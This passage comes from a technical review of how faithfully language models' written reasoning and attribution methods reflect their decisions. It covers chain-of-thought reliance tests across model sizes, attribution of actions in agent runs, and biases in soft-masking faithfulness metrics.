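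However, an easy task also limits how high the score can be. Out of 100 ARC Easy questions, the large model gets about 4 wrong without reasoning and about 4 wrong with it. Even if these are eight different questions, it answers the other 92 correctly both times. Reasoning can therefore change at most 8 answers in 100, however closely the model follows what it writes. On AQuA, where 28 percent of answers are correct in one condition and 43 percent in the other, every answer could in principle change.

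The mistakes test avoids this limit, because a model that follows a planted error will go wrong even on an easy question. ARC Easy still scored only 0.07, which is better evidence that the model didn't need its written reasoning. But the score could also be low because the model writes the rest of the chain after the mistake and may notice and correct the error, which requires close attention to the text. At least 80 percent of the planted sentences were plausible mistakes, but not all were.

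*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) uses a more recent version of this test, giving 13 models a correct or corrupted partial solution to complete. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports that the errors in that study reduced accuracy much less in larger models, and suggests that these models recover by recomputing the damaged step from the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depended less on the last part of their reasoning but were more sensitive to earlier steps. The view that larger models depend less on their written reasoning may therefore hold better for some parts of that reasoning than for others.

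### Whether the measure tracks accuracy

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size comparison on the same eight tasks with three families of open models. They measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The trend reappeared, with some exceptions. Agreement in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, formed a V shape like the original one, but its lowest point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In the Llama 2 family, agreement generally rose with size, which suggests its turning point lies below 7 billion. The FLAN-T5 models showed no trend by themselves. The table gives four of the tasks for Llama 2, with the percentage of unchanged answers first and accuracy with reasoning second.

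| Task | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 45.7 / 22.4 | 40.2 / 24.4 | 39.4 / 35.4 |
| LogiQA | 51.8 / 31.5 | 51.8 / 34.4 | 57.9 / 41.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 66.6 / 58.4 | 70.9 / 67.0 | 76.4 / 76.6 |
| ARC Easy | 75.9 / 72.8 | 82.9 / 83.1 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

On ARC Easy, the two numbers are almost identical at every size once accuracy is high. On AQuA, where the models still struggled, the largest model changed its answer most often. Both results fit a pattern based on how hard the task is for the model, but not a single pattern based on model size.

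Among the smallest models, Pythia with 70 million parameters gave the same answer with and without reasoning on all 500 ARC Easy questions it was tested on, but this was because it mostly chose the same letter regardless of the question. Only 22.8 percent of its answers were correct. The version of TruthfulQA used always lists the correct answer as A, and Pythia scored 100 percent on it without reasoning. Its score fell to 26 percent after the researchers shuffled the options.

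Bentham and colleagues corrected for this habit by asking each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time. They then divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model repeated its letter:

$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

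A weak model that always picks A scores 1 / 1 = 1. A strong model whose answer stays the same on 92 percent of questions might repeat its letter on only 25 percent, because it follows the correct option to its new position. Its score is then 0.92 / 0.25 = 3.68. The correction makes the weak model look much more faithful than the strong one, although it looked slightly less faithful before.

After the correction, accuracy also explained much more of the variation across models and tasks, 74 percent in the normalised measure compared with 2.5 percent in the original ($R^2$ = 0.025). In a second version, Bentham and colleagues left out the division and instead put the options in a different order for the two conditions, so that repeating a letter no longer counted as repeating an answer. On ARC Challenge, this cut Pythia's agreement from 99.8 to 23.0 percent, about what guessing would produce,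 while agreement for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 barely changed, from 76.8 to 75.2 percent. Accuracy explained 86 percent of the variation in this version. The researchers still preferred the normalised measure, because reordering the options while adding reasoning changes two things at once.

They conclude that the metric is too crude to measure faithfulness. If it were valid, they argue, capable models would have to reason differently from people on every task they solve well, however sensible their written reasoning looked. They reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning.

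This criticism is convincing about the word "faithful", but it leaves much of the original claim unrefuted. Some of the correlation is built into the measures, since two mostly correct sets of answers must mostly agree and a strong model must change its letter when the options are reordered. The proposed cause predicts the rest, because a model that solves a task without written reasoning will be accurate and will seldom change its answer. Bentham and colleagues show that the measure can't distinguish such a model from one whose reasoning is unfaithful, and that scores for weak models can be meaningless, but they don't show that strong models need their written reasoning on easy questions.

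Crothers and colleagues found a similar problem in small classifiers, where RoBERTa often gave the same label whatever text they deleted. Pythia's bias towards one answer letter and Llama 2's knowledge of school science likewise keep an answer the same when researchers remove text. In each case, the score depends on what the model would answer without that text, which differs between models.

### Tasks that require the written steps

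If larger models depend less on their written reasoning because they can do easy tasks without it, the trend should disappear on tasks they can't do without it. Xin tested this on 25 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each problem starts with the letters A to D in four boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes the full arrangement after every swap, so a researcher knows what each line should contain.

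Suppose the boxes hold A B C D and the first swap, of boxes 1 and 2, gives B A C D. The researcher replaces that line with D A C B, a possible but incorrect arrangement. After the next swap, of boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written line will produce D A B C, while one that has tracked the boxes internally can still produce the correct B A D C.

On this task, larger models depended more on the steps they wrote. In the Qwen 3 family, models with 0.6 billion parameters followed the false line 16 to 18 percent of the time, and models with 14 billion followed it 97 to 100 percent of the time. In Gemma 3, the rate rose from 27 percent at 1 billion parameters to 98 percent at 12 billion. Models returned to the correct arrangement in at most 6 percent of cases.

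Differences in skill could also produce this result, because a model that can't carry out a swap can't follow an edit either. Across the 25 models, the rate of following edits correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy of the written steps ($r = 0.99$). Xin therefore also measured the rate on only the problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edited line. The smallest chat version of Qwen 3 then followed 44 percent of edits instead of 18, but the rate still rose with size among the capable models. Training as a chat assistant made little difference. Qwen 3 models with 4 billion or more parameters differed by at most 3 percentage points with and without it. Lanham and colleagues had suggested that models without such training might depend more on their own text.

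The models needed their written steps because they could not solve the longer problems without them. With four or more swaps and no written steps, every capable model answered correctly about 4 percent of the time, which is the chance rate for 24 possible arrangements. With two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9 percent in the smallest Qwen 3 chat model to 58 percent in the largest. Xin expects dependence on short chains to fall eventually as models get better at solving problems without writing.

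This reconciles the two results for the sizes tested, since dependence rises or falls with size depending on whether the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. But swapping letters is an unusually pure case of step-by-step work, and the larger models scored close to the maximum, so the experiment can't show when the trend would reverse. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without a CoT, so future frontier models may not need to write out their steps on tasks where today's models do.

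### Why this trend and the upward trend can both hold

The two trends concern different properties. The early-answering and planted-mistake tests measure causal faithfulness, while the experiments in which larger models did better measure explanatory faithfulness.

Siegel and colleagues found that, of the three Llama 2 sizes, the 70-billion-parameter model scored highest on e-SNLI for mentioning influential words in its explanations. It wrote these explanations after answering, so they could not have affected the answer, but they still carried information about the decision.

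Skill at the task may drive both trends. Siegel and colleagues found that explanatory scores rise with accuracy, and Bentham and colleagues found that normalised dependence on the reasoning falls as accuracy rises. A model that is good at school science can state the fact that settles a question, and it can also answer without writing that fact down. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful, but they argue that there is less reason to assume so when the text doesn't affect the answer. They had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check.

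Capable models may store the facts from a chain of thought in their parameters and use them even when they write nothing. Bentham and colleagues propose testing this by locating the parameters that hold each fact, altering them, and comparing the effect on the answer with that of altering random parameters. If altering the located parameters makes the answer worse than altering random ones does, the written steps describe facts that the model uses, even though deleting the steps doesn't change the answer.

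The difference matters to anyone who tries to correct a model by editing its written reasoning. A doctor who fixes a wrong step in the reasoning for a model's diagnosis will expect the diagnosis to change. If the model reached its conclusion before writing, the correction may have no effect, even when the step accurately described the model's error.

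## The view that long tasks need a different notion of attribution

The evidence for the other three views comes almost entirely from models that give one answer to one input. An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads the results, and it may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If it books the wrong flight, the user wants to know where the run went wrong, and scores for the words in the agent's last prompt may not show that. People who hold the fourth view conclude that the findings from classifiers are neither true nor false of agents, because they concern a different question.

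### From one prediction to a whole run

Chaduvula and colleagues contrast a classifier's single decision with an agent's trajectory of internal states, actions and observations. Only the run as a whole succeeds or fails, and a small misreading near the start can cause problems many steps later.

Their experiments began with classifiers that separate IT job adverts from other adverts. When the researchers slightly altered the data, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for a logistic regression (rank correlation 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). They then collected agents' runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 read the log of each run and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as to choose suitable tools and to keep track of the task's state.

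On the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The agent succeeded on only two of the web tasks, so they allow almost no comparison between failed and successful runs.

Chaduvula and colleagues applied feature attribution by training a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the six marks, then using SHAP to score each mark's influence. The most influential marks were those for following the user's intent, tracking the state and using tools correctly. SHAP showed which kinds of mistake were associated with failure across many runs, but not where any particular run went wrong. They conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose individual runs.

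The experiment is too indirect to support that conclusion. It used SHAP to explain a small model with six yes-or-no inputs that left out the order of events, and it did not apply attribution to the language models that chose the actions. The proposed alternative, a rule-based reading of logs, is also only correlational, and incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45 percent) than in failed ones (32 percent). The argument that people need an explanation of the whole run is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on these results.

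### A definition and a benchmark

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, turn the idea into a task that researchers can score. They write a run as an ordered list of components, $\tau = (c_1, \ldots, c_T)$. A component can be an instruction, a message, a piece of reasoning, or a tool call together with its result. Given a target component $c_t$, usually an action, an attribution method must assign every earlier component a score

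$$s(c_i; c_t, \tau), \qquad i < t$$

and rank the components by it. The reference answer names exactly one root cause. It can also include an ordered chain of other components that contributed.

The benchmark has 1,351 trajectories. The target advances the user's task in 409 of them, is an unsafe action in 532, and is a refusal in 410. Trajectories average about 7 to 22 components, depending on the source, and the longest has 97. The root cause is two to four components before the target on average, but sometimes as many as 23.

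Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods. Leave-one-out removes one component, keeps all the others and measures how much less likely the target becomes, so it is a deletion test on whole steps. The incremental method, which they took from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveals the run one component at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the log-probability of the target $y$:

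$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_{\leq i}) - \log p(y \mid c_{\leq i-1})$$

The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated root cause first, in percent. A local cause comes immediately before the target, and a long-range cause comes earlier.

| Target | Cause | Trajectories | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | Local | 117 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| User's task | Long-range | 292 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
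| Unsafe action | Local | 189 | 41.3 | 85.2 |
| Unsafe action | Long-range | 342 | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| Refusal | Local | 205 | 18.0 | 94.6 |
| Refusal | Long-range | 204 | 12.7 | 44.6 |

The perfect scores mean little, because those runs usually offer only two candidates. Over all targets, leave-one-out found the cause in about 92 percent of local cases but only 30 percent of long-range ones. It scored 53.7 percent overall, compared with 36.9 percent for the incremental method. A rule that always picked the component just before the target, whatever it contained, would have scored 37.9 percent, so the incremental method did no better overall than that rule.

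The better method depends on the kind of target, much as the best attribution method for BERT depended on the task. The scores also measure agreement with annotations, which Chen and colleagues produced with help from language models, and they acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. A method could correctly identify what influenced the agent and still get a lower score, just as a faithful rationale can differ from the words people highlight.

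### Direct and total effects

Leave-one-out may do badly on distant causes because early steps often act through later ones. Suppose a user has asked an agent for a flight to Boston, and the run continues as follows:

1. The user adds, "Choose the cheapest one."
2. The agent searches and finds a morning flight for $120 and an afternoon flight for $260.
3. The agent writes a plan to book the morning flight.
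4. The agent books the morning flight.

Suppose also that the agent always carries out its plan. If we delete the user's instruction but leave the plan in place, the agent still books the morning flight with probability 1, so the instruction seems to have had no effect. If we instead delete the instruction and rerun the agent from that point, it has to write a new plan. If it then chooses the morning flight in 40 percent of reruns, the instruction raised the probability of this booking by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

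To define the two effects, let $p(x, m)$ be the probability of the action when the instruction is present ($x = 1$) or absent ($x = 0$) and the plan is $m$. The recorded plan is $m_1$, and $m_0$ is a plan the agent writes without the instruction. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(1, m_1) - p(0, m_1)$$

$$\text{total effect} = p(1, m_1) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(0, m_0)\,]$$

where the expectation averages over reruns. The direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 0.6. The difference between them is the indirect effect, which passes through the plan, and the plan is known as a mediator. Both numbers are correct, but a user who asks why the agent chose that flight wants the total effect. The direct effect matters to someone considering whether to erase an instruction after the agent has already made its plan.

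Leave-one-out keeps every later component, so it estimates direct effects, which fits the benchmark results. When the target advanced the user's task and the cause was distant, leave-one-out found the cause in 12.0 percent of cases. The incremental method found it in 46.9 percent, probably because it scores an early request before adding the later steps that carry its effect. The incremental method doesn't measure the total effect either, because it measures how likely the final action is before the agent has planned anything. Chen and colleagues did not rerun the agents, so mediation is a likely explanation but not a proven one.

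Zaman and Srivastava measured both kinds of effect for hints planted in multiple-choice questions, using chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. They measured the indirect effect by giving the model the original question with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint, and the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three smaller models on every dataset. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two of the three datasets, but smaller for Llama 3 8B on two. Researchers therefore have to measure how much influence passes through the written text for each model and task.

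The flight example is extreme because the instruction affects the choice only through the plan. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that models rely less on intermediate results they have written when they can solve the task directly, which matches the earlier evidence on chains of thought. An agent that could easily pick the cheapest flight without a plan might still respond to the instruction when the plan is held fixed.

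### Running the agent again

Measuring a total effect usually means rerunning the agent. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups together methods that delete or replace an event, rerun the rest of the task and compare the outcomes. One of these methods, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model take that step again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the outcome changes.

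This procedure can attribute an outcome to steps that didn't influence it. Suppose an agent greets a customer and then decides, effectively by coin toss, to issue a refund. Rerunning from the greeting changes the outcome half the time, but only because the agent makes the refund decision again. Shah's solution is to attribute the outcome to the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that is the refund decision, since rerunning from any later point changes nothing. However, enough reruns can make even a tiny effect distinguishable from zero, so the step this rule selects may depend on the number of reruns.

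Single-step tests can also mislead when a run fails only because two steps both went wrong, since each mistake looks fully responsible when the other is held in place. Shah therefore also estimates a Shapley value for each step, which divides the responsibility among them. In an artificial run with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant one, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, adding up to 0.909 against a true total of 0.91. Shah tested accuracy only on artificial runs, where the cause is known, and excluded tools with real side effects, such as flight booking, which a developer can't repeat hundreds of times to explain one run.

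*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method for finding which steps are responsible for a failed run. A language model generates several corrected versions of a step, and the method reruns everything after that step with each version. If any version turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible. This is useful for repair, but a correction may succeed by undoing an earlier mistake, so the responsible step may not be the one where the error began.

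### Locating the root cause in long runs

When rerunning is impractical, developers can ask a language model to read the log and name the step that caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 recorded steps. Annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which the agent never repaired. In half the runs, at least 48 more steps followed the marked one. One travel-planning agent, for example, recorded nightly prices as the cost of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

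With DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the logs, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2 percent of runs. The researchers' own method, which retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether the error came from an earlier instruction, reached 24.1 percent, or 37.4 percent when answers within five steps counted as correct. The five existing methods had scored 30 to 36 percent on an older benchmark that averaged 22 steps per run. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the gap. Within LongRCA Bench, accuracy was highest on the shortest runs but did not fall steadily after that.

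On a subset of 200 runs, a stronger model raised the new method's score only slightly, from 27.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 31.5 percent with Kimi K3. But people found the task hard too. Two annotators labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. Experts later resolved the disagreements, but their size suggests that some runs may not have one clear root cause. If so, low accuracy partly reflects how the task is defined.

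Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar problem in runs that averaged 28 steps on software tasks and 33 on terminal tasks, though some reached 200. Each step combines a thought, an action and its result, so these lengths aren't directly comparable with those in LongRCA Bench. The best of six frontier models found the first mistake in 26.8 percent of the software runs and 32.3 percent of the terminal runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on human labels for this purpose did better.

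Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Hard tasks alone would produce some of this clustering, but the pattern suggests that errors spread, which is a good reason not to score each step as though it contributed independently. The methods in these two studies produce a verdict from logs, so their low accuracy shows that the task is difficult, but not that attribution methods would fail at it.

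### Tracing influence through intermediate text

Other researchers in 2026 adapted attribution methods to follow influence through the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied models that reason about images. They build a matrix $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ estimates how much token $i$ contributes directly to a later token $j$, and scale it so that its largest entry is about 1. Squaring the scaled matrix $\widehat{W}$ adds up all the routes that pass through one intermediate token, cubing it covers routes through two, and so on. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the combined influence is

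$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \gamma^k \widehat{W}^k = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer routes. In the triangle problem, the contribution of 0.6 × 0.4 that reached the answer through "13" is one such route.

In one of their examples, the important evidence is an officer's cap in a photograph. Among the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence and 51st when the researchers followed only the strongest route. Adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd. Many routes that are each too weak to notice can therefore matter together. However, the calculation keeps the model's written reasoning fixed and assumes that influence multiplies along each route, so it is an estimate and does not replace rerunning the model.

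Some of these methods are not ready for agents. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces attention from the prompt through the reasoning to a clearly marked answer. It lists runs with tool calls as future work and says the attention patterns will probably become noisier in very long texts.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, also keep the model's text fixed, but they explain the reasoning and the answer together. Their method masks the input, measures how far the log-probability of the whole response changes, and divides that change among the input tokens. Applied to the flight example, the quantity to explain would be

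$$\log p(\text{plan}, \text{action} \mid x) = \log p(\text{plan} \mid x) + \log p(\text{action} \mid x, \text{plan})$$

Deleting the instruction leaves the last term unchanged but lowers the probability of the plan from 1 to 0.4 (assuming each plan has only one possible wording). The total falls by about 0.92, so the instruction gets credit without a rerun. This drop measures how much less likely the recorded text becomes, not the total effect on the booking, since a differently worded plan might have led to the same flight.

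Liang and colleagues' method had the best score on one deletion test for 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The choice of target can therefore solve part of the mediation problem without a new theory of explanation.

### A run as a series of predictions

Critics of the fourth view can reply that a trajectory is only a series of predictions, so any method that explains one prediction can explain one action. The work of Qian and colleagues supports this. They selected influential components, then scored each sentence with measures similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, computed from the action's log-probability. On eight hand-built runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 94 percent of the time the top-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked, compared with 81 percent for plain leave-one-out. But eight runs are very few,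 and agreement with annotators again measures plausibility.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) provides a better test because it applies the same attribution methods in two ways. The flat version scores the whole conversation once. The recursive version finds the turns that matter most to a statement, explains each of those turns in the same way, and continues until it reaches the system prompt or something the user wrote. When it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the call that produced it.

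In one airline conversation, the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Flat attribution gives its highest score to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Recursive attribution traces the statement to an earlier turn in which the agent judged the customer eligible, then traces that judgment to the customer's health reason and the booking record.

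On airline and retail conversations, two attention-based methods found 18 percent of the original sources when applied once to the whole transcript, and 87 percent when applied recursively, with researchers running them at every turn and connecting the results. Following the links between tool calls and results accounted for little of this gain. The finding supports the reply that existing methods can handle long tasks if they are applied recursively. It also shows why applying a classifier method once to a whole transcript fails.

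However, language models created the reference answers, and Tang and colleagues state that the scores measure agreement with those answers, not with the model's internal causes. In the airline and retail experiment, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters also explained conversations that GPT-4.1 had written. The recursive approach still did better when models explained their own text. But it raised the share of sources found from 39.8 to 76.5 percent even for a method that only compares the meaning of passages, without using a model's internals. Some of the success therefore comes from finding where information first appeared, which isn't always what caused the agent to act.

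The reply also has a limit that better attribution can't remove, because the model doesn't generate a tool's results. If the agent had searched for flights on another day, it would have seen different prices and perhaps made a different plan. The recorded text doesn't contain those prices, so analyzing it can't show what the agent would have done with them. Tang and colleagues link each result to its call, which shows that the result depended on the call, but measuring how much the call mattered requires running the search again.

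## Whether deletion tests still measure faithfulness in large generative models

Researchers who think the older findings carry over and those who think larger models do better have both compared deletion scores across models. Zhou and colleagues compared RoBERTa with Vicuna, and Heyen and colleagues compared four sizes of DeBERTa. These comparisons depend on the assumption that a drop in output means the same thing in every model. The history of one family of metrics bears on that assumption. Researchers developed the metrics on relatives of BERT, applied them to generative models and later found a bias in them.

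### Soft masking

The standard comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics remove or keep whole words. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) objected that this ignores how much importance an attribution method gives each word. If two methods both choose "like" and "movie", they get the same score, even if one rates the words equally and the other puts nearly all the weight on "like". Removing whole words also produces the out-of-distribution inputs that had troubled earlier researchers.

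Their alternative damages every word in proportion to its score. A model represents word $i$ as a list of numbers $x_i$, and soft masking multiplies each number by a random 0 or 1:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that each of a word's numbers is kept. If $a_i$ is the word's attribution score, between 0 and 1, then $q_i = a_i$ in the sufficiency test and $q_i = 1 - a_i$ in the comprehensiveness test. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 percent of its numbers in the sufficiency test and loses about 80 percent in the comprehensiveness test. Both results are scaled by the effect of blanking the whole input. A higher result is better on both tests, whereas a lower one was better in the original version of sufficiency.

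Zhao and Aletras checked the metrics themselves by measuring how often each one rated a real attribution as more faithful than a random one, using BERT and two related models on four classification tasks. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 and 34.9 percent. The soft versions did better, but a metric that rates a real explanation above a random one about half the time is a weak measure of faithfulness. Ties may account for some of the low figures, since they count as failures. The check also depends on real attributions being more faithful than random ones, but Atanasova and colleagues had found that they often were not on long film reviews.

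### From classifiers to generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, applied the soft metrics to six generative models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Because these models choose from a whole vocabulary instead of a few labels, the probability of any one token was too sensitive to be useful. That probability often fell almost to zero when they damaged the input, whichever words they damaged.

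They therefore measured the change in the whole distribution over the next token. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions before and after masking, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary, the Hellinger distance is

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance when the input is blank, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when important words tend to survive, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to disappear. The metrics become

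$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

For longer outputs, they computed these at every fifth token and took the average.

The attribution method in ReAGent, which has the same name as the paper, starts with random scores. It replaces 30 percent of the words with substitutes proposed by RoBERTa and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. A large fall raises the scores of the replaced words and lowers the others. The process repeats until the model ranks the target among its top three tokens without the lowest-scoring 70 percent of words.

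The table shows soft comprehensiveness for four of the eight methods, averaged over three text-generation tasks. Each figure is the logarithm of the ratio between the method's score and the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random.

| Method | OPT 350M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B | GPT-2 354M | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 2.19 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 3.20 | 5.47 | 3.92 |
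| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3.44 | 2.94 |
| LIME | 0.22 | −1.43 | −1.48 | 2.27 | 3.47 | 2.09 |
| Attention | 0.01 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 1.39 |

ReAGent's score rises steadily with size in the OPT family, but in the GPT family it peaks at 1.5 billion parameters. LIME is second best on GPT-2 1.5B and worse than random on the two larger OPT models. So the old finding that the best method depends on the model holds here too. ReAGent's apparent advantage is harder to interpret, because the soft metrics turned out to give higher scores for something besides faithfulness.

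### A bias towards high scores

Soft masking uses the attribution scores as probabilities, so a method with higher scores overall leaves more of the text intact in the sufficiency test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, pointed out that this makes the comparison unfair. In their version, each word survives or disappears whole. With scores $s_1, \ldots, s_m$, the expected share of words that survive is simply the mean score:

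$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Take the four-word review "a superb, moving film" and two methods that rank its words in the same order.

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| moving | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Method A keeps an average of 1.2 words and method B keeps 2.4. Suppose the model's output depends only on "superb". Keeping that word leaves the output unchanged, and removing it gives the same output as an empty input. Soft sufficiency then equals the probability of keeping "superb", which is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. A useless method that gave every word a score of 0.95 would beat both, with a soft sufficiency of 0.95. Comprehensiveness has the same fault, because higher scores remove more words.

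Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the mean equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With a target of 0.3, method A needs no change and method B needs an $\alpha$ of about 3.1, which gives the last column of the table. The sufficiency score is now 0.6 for A and 0.72 for B. B still does better because its corrected scores separate "superb" more sharply from the other words. The useless method falls to 0.3. Since any single target is arbitrary, Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

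They showed the bias on film reviews classified by Llama 3.1 8B. Grad-ELLM, in the table, is their own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

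Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, apparently because random scoring left far more of each review in place. The uncorrected figures therefore don't show which method best identified the words that mattered.

### Results after the correction

Huang and Chan then applied the corrected metrics to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. No method dominated on sufficiency. Excluding ReAGent, the seven real methods averaged between 0.487 and 0.505 on one model and between 0.454 and 0.467 on the other. Random attributions scored 0.427 and 0.365, so the methods did better than random, but their scores barely differed from one another.

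Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead is fragile. For one model it scored 0.520, against 0.517 for the next method and 0.499 for random. For the other it scored 0.919 against 0.887, but the whole lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On the other four tasks it averaged 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for plain attention. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by trying several settings for how many of the model's layers it used and keeping the best one for each dataset.

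ReAGent did no better than random on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.761 against 0.779 for one model and 0.502 against 0.499 for the other. These results leave the original ranking unsupported, but they don't show that it was wrong or that ReAGent's earlier success was an artefact of the bias. Huang and Chan used different models from Zhao and Shan and limited ReAGent to 32 steps to reduce computation. In Zhao and Shan's experiments, it had needed between 108 and 364 steps on average.

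Huang and Chan also found that real attributions beat random ones only when the target share of words kept was above about half. They suggest that the tasks may need a lot of context, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order. The masking itself could also be responsible. Their version of soft masking blanks whole words, which makes it less gentle than soft masking was meant to be, and they accept that the masked inputs may still differ from natural text.

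### Comparing one text with another

Soft masking requires access to a model's internal representation of each word, so outsiders can't apply it to proprietary models. They can still delete sentences from a prompt and ask for a new response, which needs only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to use this kind of deletion. They gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a short biography. An attribution method then had to select the facts responsible for one target sentence in the biography.

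If $x_S$ is the set of selected facts, $y_T$ the target sentence and $F$ a measure of how well a new biography preserves the target, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T)$$

Comprehensiveness now measures what remains after the deletion, so lower is better, the reverse of the older definition. The difference between the two is the faithfulness gap, which should be large and positive for a good explanation.

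The result depends heavily on the choice of $F$, a problem that barely arises when the output is one label. Rezaee and colleagues tried three versions of $F$. The first uses a separate classifier to judge whether the new biography implies the target. The second measures the similarity between the target and the closest sentence in the new text. The third is the probability the model assigns to the original sentence when given the reduced prompt. The table shows the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B.

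| Facts selected by | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama itself, when asked | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

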